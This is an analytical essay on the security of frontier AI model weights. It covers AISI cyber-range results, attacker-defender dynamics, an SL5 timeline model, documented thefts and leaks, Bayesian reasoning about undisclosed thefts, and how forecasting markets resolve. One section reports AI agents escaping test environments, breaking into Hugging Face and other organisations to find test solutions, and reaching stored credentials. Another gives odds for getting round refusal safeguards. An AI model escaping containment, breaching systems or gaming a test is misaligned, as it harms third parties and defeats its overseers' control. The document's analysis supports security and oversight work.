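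Long tasks aren't necessarily the hardest. Mythos Preview never failed AISI's longest tasks but passed only 68.6 per cent of the expert-level tasks in AISI's advanced suite, and GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

### Attacks on whole networks

Stealing model weights takes many steps in the right order, and an AI model that does each step well may still fail to complete the sequence. AISI tests whether models can complete such sequences in cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. "Zero Energy" is much harder because it has stronger protections and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

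| Range | Model | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None; 16 of 32 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10; 22 steps on average |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
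| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI reported the earlier Mythos result as the first complete solution of The Last Ones. The improvement from three successes to six could be luck, because ten runs are too few to distinguish a true rate of 30 per cent from one of 60. The difference between the models on Zero Energy is too large to be luck. Even so, twelve successes in twelve runs show only that the true success rate is above about 78 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

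AISI announced the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It had spent five months building the range and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Even specialists who test these models every month can underestimate them, so forecasters who wrote in 2025 deserve some leniency.

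The price matters as much as the success rate. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Both sums are within the $1,000 budget that RAND assigns to an amateur attacker. The median time also fell, from 42.6 hours to 15.4.

An amateur couldn't get this result just by buying access to the models, though, because AISI had switched off their safeguards. Nobody was watching the network, some Windows protections were off, and a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The network was also small and had no cloud services. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore warned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that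 the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. He also said that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Tests on real products show both how fast models are improving and where they still fail. The security firm Irregular gave them 226 challenges on current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Neither solved any in the top difficulty class, and Astra had no success against fully hardened targets. On separate tasks about avoiding detection, Astra scored 52 per cent and Sol 51. For a company that monitors its network closely, that lack of progress is the most encouraging number of the year. (Irregular did the work with OpenAI,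 which had an interest in both a capable model and a reassuring report.)

### The case for the defenders

Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find software flaws, but a patch protects everyone who installs it from any attacker using that flaw. Defenders can therefore gain an advantage if they get the best models first. In 2026 Anthropic tried to arrange this by limiting Mythos Preview to trusted defenders. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that the company also launched an initiative of more than $100 million to secure critical software. The model reportedly found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years.

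Patching the most obvious flaws makes attacks harder, but a capable model will look for others. In a test on the Firefox browser, described in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, almost every successful attack relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla has since fixed. When Anthropic removed those two from the test, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models by exploiting other flaws.

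AI companies can also use their models for security work other than patching. In Dean's scenario, for example, AI reduces the number of researchers who could be bribed and monitors those who remain. OpenAI already uses AI to monitor everything Astra does inside the company. According to Astra's system card, OpenAI also encrypts saved copies of the model and requires an evaluation of its behaviour before staff may use it.

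Safeguards on public models make it harder for attackers to get the same help. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get around its rules on hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who made eight independent attempts would still have about an even chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51). But a real attack takes many requests, and OpenAI can close an account that keeps making them.

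### The case that attackers gain first

If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, an open model as good as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, will appear between January and April 2027. Haigh also expects such models during 2027. The gap could widen again, because AISI measured it before any open model had matched the April jump. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model, and no developer can monitor how people use it. Such a model may also be cheap to run. A full run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far.

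A state can steal the weights of a leading model instead of waiting for an open release. It then has the model's hacking ability without safeguards and can use it to attack another company.

Defenders also have to find every way in and install the fixes everywhere, while attackers need only one. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours instead of days and to disconnect systems they can't patch, which few large organisations can do today. AI-assisted attacks recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI wrote in the same week that it saw no evidence of the acceleration slowing.

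Most of this evidence is about ordinary organisations. A leading AI company is in a better position because it has its own best model months before anyone outside and employs people who know how to use it. In software security, it could plausibly stay ahead of criminals, and perhaps of states that rely on open models. Its advantage is smaller against bribery, tampering by suppliers and break-ins, because those defences depend on people, chips and buildings.

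### What the balance does to an SL5 date

A company working towards SL5 has to catch up with attackers who keep improving. Suppose it starts in January 2027 and would need 36 months of work at today's pace to stop the OC5 attackers of that month. Let s be the months of work it completes in each calendar month, including help from AI. Let g be the months of extra work that attackers' progress creates in the same time. The company then reaches SL5 after:

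36 ÷ (s − g) months

Suppose also that its secure building takes 30 months, whatever AI does.

| Assumption | s | g | Time needed | SL5 reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI changes nothing | 1 | 0 | 36 months | January 2030 |
| AI helps defenders more | 1.5 | 0.25 | 29 months, but the building takes 30 | July 2029 |
| AI helps defenders far more | 3 | 0.25 | 13 months, but the building takes 30 | July 2029 |
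| AI helps both sides equally | 1.5 | 0.5 | 36 months | January 2030 |
| Attackers gain moderately | 1 | 0.25 | 48 months | January 2031 |
| Attackers gain a great deal | 1 | 0.75 | 144 months | January 2039 |
| Attackers improve as fast as the company works | 1 | 1 | Unlimited | Never |

All these values are invented, but the asymmetry between defenders and attackers doesn't depend on them. AI that helps defenders brings SL5 forward by six months at most, because the building becomes the slowest part, but AI that helps attackers can delay it by years. A forecaster who expects AI to favour defence should therefore bring an SL5 date forward only a little, unless AI can also replace the slow physical measures.

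The long delays are less likely for SL5 than for lower levels. An OC5 attacker already has 1,000 experts, so extra hacking labour from AI helps it less than it would help a criminal gang. AI also can't supply the decades of access to networks and suppliers that set a state at the OC5 level apart. Dean tentatively expects that through 2028 both countries will approach a "defense favoured limit", where further progress helps defenders more than attackers. If so, g in the formula would shrink as the work goes on, and the company would finish sooner than it would if g were constant.

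Better attackers can also persuade a company to start earlier. Astra's hacking ability had this effect at OpenAI in August 2026. If a similar shock led the company in the example to start in January 2027 instead of January 2028, the earlier start would fully offset the delay from moderately better attackers.

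## What known thefts, leaks and intrusions can show

Past break-ins show what attackers have actually done to AI companies, rather than what hacking tests suggest they could do. The public cases up to early December 2026 include stolen research secrets, leaked weights, unauthorised use of a restricted model, and AI agents that left their test environments. None is a confirmed theft of a leading company's closed weights by outsiders. Such a theft may never have happened, or it may have gone unnoticed or unannounced. The known cases help a forecaster judge which is more likely, because they show who revealed similar events and how long that took.

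### How the cases became public

| Date | What the people responsible got | Who they were | How it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Over 2,000 pages on Google's AI chips and data-centre software | An employee, Linwei Ding | Criminal charges in March 2024 | Nearly two years after the first upload |
| Early 2023 | Design details from discussions among OpenAI's staff | An outside hacker | The New York Times, July 2024 | More than a year |
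| March 2023 | Weights of Meta's first Llama model | Presumably someone with approved access | A download link on an internet forum | None |
| 2025 and 2026 | Outputs of US models, allegedly for distillation | Chinese competitors, according to OpenAI and Anthropic | The companies' own accusations | Unknown |
| April 2026 | Use of Claude Mythos Preview | A small online group that included a contractor | Bloomberg | About two weeks |
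| October 2026 | Data from Fireworks AI, reportedly including model weights | Criminals in one breach, unidentified attackers in the other | Notices from Fireworks and its customers | About two weeks for the later breach |

Incidents stayed secret longest when everyone involved preferred secrecy. Whoever leaked Llama published the weights, so that leak was public immediately. Ding hid what he was doing from Google, and OpenAI's executives chose not to announce the 2023 break-in. A state that stole weights would probably want to use them quietly for as long as possible, and the company might not want to disclose the theft either. Such a theft would therefore resemble the cases in the table that were slow to become public. The slowest of these may be missing from the table because they are still secret.

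### Thefts by outsiders

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company houses and builds its models, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times story carried by The Star. OpenAI lost algorithmic secrets but, as far as has been reported, no weights, which fits Dean's view that secrets are harder to protect than weights.

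OpenAI's executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They didn't tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024). The breach became public 15 months later because two people who knew about it spoke to a newspaper. By the same reasoning, a company could keep quiet about stolen weights, which contain no customer records in the ordinary sense.

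Outsiders appear to have obtained model weights during two breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other companies and is not a leading developer. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators attributed the first breach to a well-known criminal group seeking money. In the second, attackers reached the company's development machines through a cloud provider that hosted them, and got "datasets and other AI-related data". Inc. Russia is more specific, listing model weights among what Fireworks said was exposed. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays a Bloomberg report, mentions partially created models but connects them with the first breach.

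Fireworks specialises in open models, so some of these files may have been customised versions of models that anyone can download. Someone who predicted that "hackers will steal AI model weights in 2026" could still claim to have been right. A forecast about the security of leading developers therefore has to be limited to named companies and to weights that were not already public.

First announcements can also be wrong about what a thief took. According to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*, Notion, a software company that used Fireworks, learned of the breach on 2 November, when it seemed to involve only synthetic test data. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the attackers might have real customer records, and on 8 November the two companies knew which ones. If a forecast question had closed on 3 November, a judge would have concluded that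 no customer data was lost.

Distillation is harder to classify as theft because the copier uses the model through its public service. A trader commenting on Manifold's prediction market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have spoken of distillation on an "industrial scale". Most of the evidence is in the companies' own account records, and they have a commercial interest in accusing competitors. But a distiller has to send many requests to the company whose model it is copying, so the company is more likely to notice it than a thief who copies a file once.

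Distillation may also become cheaper. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that researchers at the security firm Xint found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses a long session so that a model can continue it. The flaw let them move reasoning traces, the working a model produces before it answers, from one model to another. These traces are more useful for training a rival than answers alone. A distiller could have exploited the flaw, but the finding isn't evidence that anyone did.

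### Leaks and thefts by insiders

The theft at Google is the best-documented case because prosecutors had to prove it in court. Linwei Ding copied confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account for about a year, according to *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). The files described Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and the network cards that connect them. During that time, he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

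None of this required hacking skill, and a limit on outgoing traffic would not have stopped Ding. If a page holds about 3 kilobytes of text, 2,000 pages come to 6 megabytes. That is 6,000 times the 1 kilobyte that Dean takes as the amount worth stealing, but tiny compared with a file of weights. Google's entry records could also have misled an investigator. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that Ding had an intern use his identification card several times while Ding was in China, so that he seemed to be at the office.

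Thiergart cited the case in 2025 to show that insiders could steal even from Google, which most people see as a leader in security. The theft is good evidence that Google protected its technical documents poorly in 2022 and 2023. It is weaker evidence about model weights, which a company can guard more tightly than the documents its engineers use every day, and little can be inferred from it about Google's security in 2026.

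The court case shows how hard it is to prove that a state was behind a theft. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but left the trade secret convictions in place, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge looked at the period from May 2022 to April 2023, when Ding copied the files. Ding did not apply to a Chinese government talent programme until months later.

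On 1 September the judge sentenced Linwei Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The prison term was above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports. A forecast that "China will steal AI secrets from a US company" would have been right in January and probably wrong in August, although the facts of the theft had not changed. Forecasters can avoid this by predicting the theft and the Chinese government's role separately.

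Llama is the only case in the table in which a major developer's full model weights leaked. Meta was giving the model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted a public download link. The leak shows how little control a developer has over copies it hands out, but it isn't evidence about the security of Meta's data centres, because Meta had already sent the weights outside the company.

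The group that got into Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 could use the model but never had its weights. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's account that the group met in a private chat and that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. They guessed the model's location, partly from information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. They had access from the day Anthropic announced the model and still had it when the story appeared.

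Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* dates the announcement to two weeks before news of Anthropic's investigation. Anthropic found no evidence that the incident had affected its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. A company can also cut off anyone using its model without permission, but it can't get stolen weights back.

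David Lindner, chief information security officer of Contrast Security, drew a much stronger conclusion, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that if a random online group had got in, China already had too. His reasoning about the number of people is sound, because although Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 companies, thousands of their employees probably had access, and each was a possible way in. But the group's success shows only that entry was easy, not that China got in. Even if China did, it would have been able to use the model but would not necessarily have had a copy.

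### AI agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models got out onto the internet and worked out that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the test's solutions. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for them, according to OpenAI. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that investigators recovered records of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The models ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored passwords and keys, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

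Other companies had similar problems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A week later, Meta reported that its most advanced coding model had entered another company's systems and made changes there, according to *Enda en KI-modell hacket utenfor testmiljøet* (Mehammer, 2026).

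These incidents are evidence about containment and detection, because a company needs to know what is happening inside its own network whether the intruder is a model or a spy. A forecaster shouldn't count them as thefts, since the agents were not stealing weights.

In these incidents, companies believed their test environments were closed when they weren't. OpenAI had described its own as "highly isolated", according to TechCentral's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*. Three developers made this kind of mistake within a few months, so it probably wasn't one team's carelessness. A forecaster should give less weight to a company's statement that a network is isolated unless someone has tested it by trying to get out.

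The evidence on detection is mixed. OpenAI's security team noticed the unusual activity itself, which is better than hearing about it from the victim. But by the time the two companies were in contact, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and begun to reconstruct it. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had got into some internal datasets and credentials, but it did not name a culprit. OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were responsible (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*).

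The agents were also easier to notice than a state's hackers would be, because they took around 3,500 recorded actions a day and had no need to stay hidden for months. If a company takes several days to understand an intrusion this busy, it could easily overlook a careful one. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since OpenAI expected its models to attack things during the test, which made hacking look less suspicious than it would elsewhere.

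In a fast theft, the time it takes to stop an intruder matters as much as the chance of noticing one. According to a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November, the company detected its agent's behaviour within minutes in the incident of 20 September, but the training run continued for another two hours before people stepped in. International Business Times UK reported this account, which no court has tested. In two hours, the thieves in AI 2027 could have copied a 10-terabyte model many times over, so OpenAI's new 35-second cut-off could make a real difference.

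The safeguards that stop attackers from getting help from AI can also slow down the people investigating them. According to James, Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the records of the attack, but Anthropic's models refused, so it used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model.

The incidents also give some idea of how much companies disclose. The first public accounts left out Modal Labs, a cloud company through which the agents had reached a customer's flawed code. Fortune (2026) confirmed the company's name after Reuters reported it. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of its agents but had made only 27 public. If this is true, OpenAI disclosed at most about a third of the cases. Many of the others may have been trivial, and not all of the 80 were successful attacks. OpenAI did publish a long report on the July incident and asked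 METR and another outside group, Redwood Research, to examine the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026).

### What silence proves

A trader on Manifold observed in 2026 that nobody had documented a theft of weights from a major developer in the two and a half years that a market on the subject had been running. To estimate from this how likely it is that no theft occurred, we need to know how likely a theft seemed beforehand, how likely someone would be to detect it, and how likely they would then be to make it public.

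Suppose we start with a 50 per cent chance that a state has stolen a leading model's weights. Take a 47 per cent chance of detection and a 50 per cent chance of disclosure after detection. Now imagine 2,000 possible histories, with a theft in 1,000 of them. Somebody detects the theft in 470 and discloses it in 235, so 765 histories contain a theft that the public hasn't heard of. The 1,000 histories without a theft are silent too. Among all the silent histories, the share with a theft is:

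765 ÷ (765 + 1,000) ≈ 43 per cent

Years without a public report have reduced the probability by only seven percentage points. The table shows how the answer changes with other inputs. All the inputs are illustrative, including the 50 per cent we started with.

| Chance of theft beforehand | Chance of detection | Chance of disclosure if detected | Chance of theft after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
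| 50% | 47% | 50% | 43% |
| 50% | 47% | 10% | 49% |
| 50% | 47% | 100% | 35% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% | 47% |
| 50% | 90% | 90% | 16% |
| 10% | 47% | 50% | 8% |
| 80% | 47% | 50% | 75% |

When no theft has been reported, the estimated chance that one happened depends mostly on the starting estimate, unless detection and disclosure are both very likely. The lack of a report gives people little reason to change their minds, whether they thought a theft unlikely or were convinced of one. Even if every detected theft became public, the lack of a report would lower the first estimate only to 35 per cent, because more than half of all thefts would go undetected.

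The 47 per cent comes from the January 2025 poll, which asked about detection by the US government in under a month. The figure is a weak basis for this calculation because a government has much longer than a month to discover a theft from 2023. A company and a government may also discover different things, since the company sees its own network, while an intelligence agency may see the stolen model in the thief's possession.

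The disclosure figure is even less certain. If we use the third from California's complaint, the answer rises from 43 to 46 per cent. A theft of weights would be a much bigger event than most incidents in that complaint, so more people would know about it and might talk. But a government that learned of the theft from its own spies would have a strong reason to stay silent, because an announcement could expose them.

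Silence is also better evidence against an old theft than against a recent one, because an old theft has had more time to become public. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that a theft happened two years ago, a 25 per cent chance that one happened in the past six months, and a 50 per cent chance of neither. Suppose also that an old theft would have had a 60 per cent chance of becoming public by now, and a recent one only 5 per cent. If no theft has become public, the chance of an old one falls to 12 per cent and the chance of a recent one rises to 28 per cent. The total chance of a theft is still 40 per cent, most of it from the past six months. The absence of news about older thefts is therefore little reassurance to a company that has improved its security in that time.

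Silence is much stronger evidence against a long series of thefts. With the original figures, each theft has a 76.5 per cent chance of staying out of the news. If the cases are independent, the chance that none has become public is 45 per cent after three thefts (0.765³) and 4 per cent after twelve (0.765¹²). The public record therefore fits easily with one, two or three hidden thefts, but a dozen would be surprising. (Real cases are not fully independent, because investigators who find one theft may look for others, and a policy of secrecy would hide them all.)

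### Base rates from espionage

Forecasters can also estimate the chance of a theft from how often spies have succeeded against comparable targets. This base rate is a useful starting estimate for the calculation above, provided the targets really are comparable.

The attack on the software company SolarWinds shows how much the choice of comparison matters. The attackers, whom investigators linked to Russian intelligence, hid a back door in its software updates. Nevo describes the operation in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. About 18,000 organisations installed the back door, but the attackers planted further malware in only a little over 200 of them, or about 1 per cent. They picked the most valuable targets by hand, including Microsoft, the Pentagon and the security firm FireEye. An AI company with a leading model would be a similarly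 valuable target, so 1 per cent would be far too low an estimate of its risk.

The attackers had about 14 months of undetected access. Nevo says they copied very large amounts of information, but outsiders don't fully know what it was, because governments keep such details secret and companies try to play down the damage. Someone trying to settle a forecast about stolen weights might likewise learn that a state had access to a company's systems for a year but never find out whether it took the model.

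In November 2026, the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence discovered a breach of a system they use to analyse public information. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the attack didn't touch classified systems and that early signs pointed to China. No official has said who was responsible or whether the attackers took any data. As in the 2023 OpenAI hack, the attackers got into a less protected network rather than the most sensitive one. This supports the case for isolating weights on a separate network. The pattern may also reflect which breaches become public, since agencies have more reason to hide a breach of their classified systems.

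Nevo's other examples of breaches include Iran's secret nuclear programme and most US national security agencies. They show that even very careful defenders sometimes fail. They don't show what share of attacks succeed, because nobody outside the spy agencies knows how many attempts failed.

The usual comparison for insiders is the Manhattan Project, from which Dean took his starting figure of 0.5 per cent, or five spies among 1,000 people. Five is a small number to generalise from. If we treat it as a random result, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.16 to 1.2 per cent. In a group of 100 people with access to a company's secrets, the chance of at least one spy would then be between 15 and 69 per cent. Even if AI companies are exactly like the Manhattan Project, we can't tell from the historical figure whether a spy in such a group is unlikely or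 probable.

AI companies differ from the Manhattan Project in two ways besides the weaker pull of ideology. A physicist at Los Alamos couldn't have used stolen plans to found a company, as Ding tried to do with Google's. The project's scientists also worked on guarded sites where censors read their mail, while AI researchers go home in the evening and change employers often. The project's rate may be too high for an AI company because ideology is a weaker motive there, or too low because employees can profit from theft and controls are looser. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

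The atomic spies also show that thefts can stay hidden from the public for years, even after a government detects them. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who gave the Soviet Union details of the plutonium bomb, confessed only in 1950, about five years after the project had built it. By then American codebreakers had also found signs in Soviet messages that another physicist, Theodore Hall, was a spy. The government never prosecuted him, because doing so would have revealed that it could read the messages, and it didn't publish them until 1995, about 45 years later.

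## Questions on forecasting platforms and how they resolve

If a theft can stay hidden for decades, a public forecasting question about one needs a rule for deciding the answer. The websites Metaculus and Manifold host several questions about the theft of AI models. On Metaculus, people enter probabilities and the site combines them, usually as a median. On Manifold, people trade shares that pay one unit of mana, the site's play money, if the event happens. Traders treat a price of 0.41 as a 41 per cent chance. A question "resolves" when the site or the question's creator decides the answer, normally Yes or No.

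The oldest relevant question, Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), was about OPT-175B, a language model that Meta had shared with approved researchers. Metaculus' *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier* covers all leading developers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July* (2026) considered whether the agents had also taken OpenAI's own weights. Manifold's *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of* is about a company's announcement, and its *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights from a* is about whether a Russian actor will be publicly blamed for a theft.

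| Event, with the deciding words | Platform | People | Probability | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B's weights become "publicly available via a leak or hack by 2023" | Metaculus | 57 | 1% | Resolved No in January 2023 |
| A frontier lab's weights "be stolen or leaked before January 1, 2030" | Metaculus | 6 | 65%, but see below | December 2024 |
| It will "be confirmed before 2027" that the agents took OpenAI weights | Metaculus | 14 | 7% | September 2026 |
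| Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic announces weights "compromised in a cyberattack before 2027" | Manifold | 36 | 41% | May 2026 |
| A Russian actor is "publicly attributed with stealing weights from a frontier AI developer before 2030" | Manifold | 3 | 50% | December 2025 |

The 65 per cent may be one user's guess at what the others thought, rather than the group's forecast. Metaculus displayed it under the label "Your forecast of Crowd Median", next to 57 per cent for "Your forecast". Even if it was the true median, it came from six people almost two years ago.

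The 57 forecasters on OPT-175B correctly expected no leak, but a single No doesn't show that 1 per cent was a better estimate than 10. Their mean was 3.4 per cent, so at least a few of them gave the leak a much higher chance than the median. Two months after the question closed, somebody posted the weights of Llama, which Meta had shared with researchers in much the same way. If the question had covered any model that Meta shared this way, with a deadline in April instead of January, it would have resolved Yes.

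### Stolen, leaked, announced, attributed, confirmed

Weights are stolen when someone copies them without permission, whether or not anybody notices. A leak can happen without a break-in, as it presumably did with Llama, so Llama would count for the "stolen or leaked" question but not for the Manifold market that requires a cyberattack. Questions also differ in what counts as a leak. Manifold's *When will the weights for Apple's on-device LLM be leaked* requires that people be able to download the weights, so a researcher's demonstration isn't enough. A state that stole a model's weights and kept them to itself would not have leaked them in this sense.

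The Manifold market resolves Yes only if one of the four companies discloses the attack and believes that someone stole the weights of a proprietary model. If a US intelligence agency said that China had OpenAI's weights and OpenAI denied it, the market would resolve No. The thief has reasons to stay silent. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* points out that exposure would harm a state diplomatically and that AI companies might respond by tightening their security, which would make the next theft harder.

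Attribution requires someone to name the culprit, which may not happen even when the theft is public. Nobody has publicly identified the attackers in the second breach at Fireworks AI, for example. Under the Russia market's unusually detailed rules, a government statement, sanctions or an indictment is enough, as is an account from the victim or a large security firm if a major news outlet corroborates it. Blaming "state-sponsored actors" without naming Russia is not enough, and a denial from the victim counts heavily against a Yes. But an indictment is only an accusation, and the court in Linwei Ding's case later departed far from it, at least on the question of whether a government benefited.

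"Confirmed" sounds stricter than the other words, but a forecaster has to know who must confirm the event and by when. If OpenAI's agents took weights in July 2026 and the company confirmed it in February 2027, the Metaculus question would still resolve No. There is little reason to think the agents took weights, since by OpenAI's account they were trying to get the solutions to a test.

One Manifold question combined two of these events in its title: "China has/already had access to GPT-4 weights; proof before 2025". Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a page that lists one user's markets, shows its price as 5 per cent, with 15 traders. Someone who was certain that China had the weights but expected no proof could have agreed with that price. A question can also require much less than proof. In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 91 per cent chance that an AI system would be "reported" to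 have broken into another computer by itself before 2033, and the Hugging Face incident appears to meet that description.

Most of the questions about theft resolve on disclosure, so their probabilities combine the chance of a theft with the chance of hearing about it. With the earlier illustrative figures (47 per cent for detection, then 50 per cent for disclosure), even a certain theft would have only a 23.5 per cent chance of being announced. To justify the 41 per cent on Manifold, traders would have to be certain of about two independent thefts (1 − 0.765² ≈ 0.41), or think that detection and disclosure are much more likely than in this example. The theft, detection and disclosure would also all have to happen in the market's remaining time, which was less than eight months.

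A change in the law could therefore raise such a price even if security stayed the same. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, notes that other industries have incident-reporting rules and that regulators called resident examiners work inside major banks. If similar rules for AI companies raised the chance of disclosure from 50 to 90 per cent, the chance of an announcement after one theft would rise from 23.5 to 42 per cent. If the rules also made companies more careful, a reader might take the higher price as a sign of weaker defences when the defences had improved.

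Numbers in a question can be as ambiguous as words. Metaculus' *Will the estimated training FLOPs of any exfiltrated AI exceed the indicated* pairs a series of years with amounts of computing power, measured in FLOPs, or single arithmetic operations. The first pair is 2026 and "10e26", which in scientific notation means 10 × 10²⁶, or 10²⁷, though the writer may have meant 10²⁶. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model at* (2025) gives the largest known training run in September 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, as about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs. Stealing Grok 4 would therefore have been enough to meet a threshold of 10²⁶. With a threshold of 10²⁷, no model known at that time was big enough to count, so the answer would have been No however badly companies protected their weights.

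The amount then grows a hundredfold by 2028. A forecaster who gives a low probability for that year may expect good security, or may doubt that anyone will have trained a model that large by then.

### Few traders and distant dates

One bet of 78 mana by an automated trader moved the price of the announcement market from 43.3 to 39.6 per cent. Manifold offers new users 1,000 mana to start trading, so a single newcomer could have moved the price much further. The automated trader's own estimate was 18 per cent, which gave its bet an expected profit of about 31 mana, a return of 40 per cent in under eight months. In a busy market, other traders would have taken such an opportunity until it disappeared, but here the price was still 41 per cent. Mana is play money, so traders have less reason to look for these opportunities than they would on Kalshi or Polymarket, where people bet real money.

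This doesn't show that 18 per cent was right. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the best human forecasters on Metaculus were still ahead of individual bots in May 2026 and had won every quarterly comparison by a large margin. It adds that the bots keep improving. A second automated trader on the same market estimated about 25 per cent, partly because AI 2027 has China stealing a model in early 2027 and not in 2026. Prices that rest partly on the scenario can't serve as an independent check on it.

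The 41 per cent is also out of date. If an announcement was equally likely on every remaining day of 2026, and none of the four companies had made one by early December, the chance of one before the deadline was down to about 6 per cent.

In a market with fewer traders, the price can change greatly within a month. AlphaFold 3 is a Google DeepMind model that predicts the structure of proteins, and the company gives its weights only to approved applicants. On 15 December 2024, the four traders on Manifold's *Will AlphaFold 3 weights be leaked by 2025-01-31* put the chance of a leak at 75 per cent. By 10 January there were six traders and the price had fallen to 11 per cent. If the chance of a leak had been the same every day, those 26 days would have lowered the price only to about 46 per cent. News could explain the rest of the fall, but two additional traders were enough to cause it.

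The Russia market's 50 per cent may be little more than a starting price, since it has only three traders. It is also hard to reconcile with the 65 per cent on Metaculus. Almost any theft that satisfies the Russia market would also count as "stolen or leaked", so the two figures imply a 77 per cent chance (0.50 ÷ 0.65) that Russia would be publicly blamed if any theft or leak occurred. Few people who study the subject would put Russia so far ahead of China.

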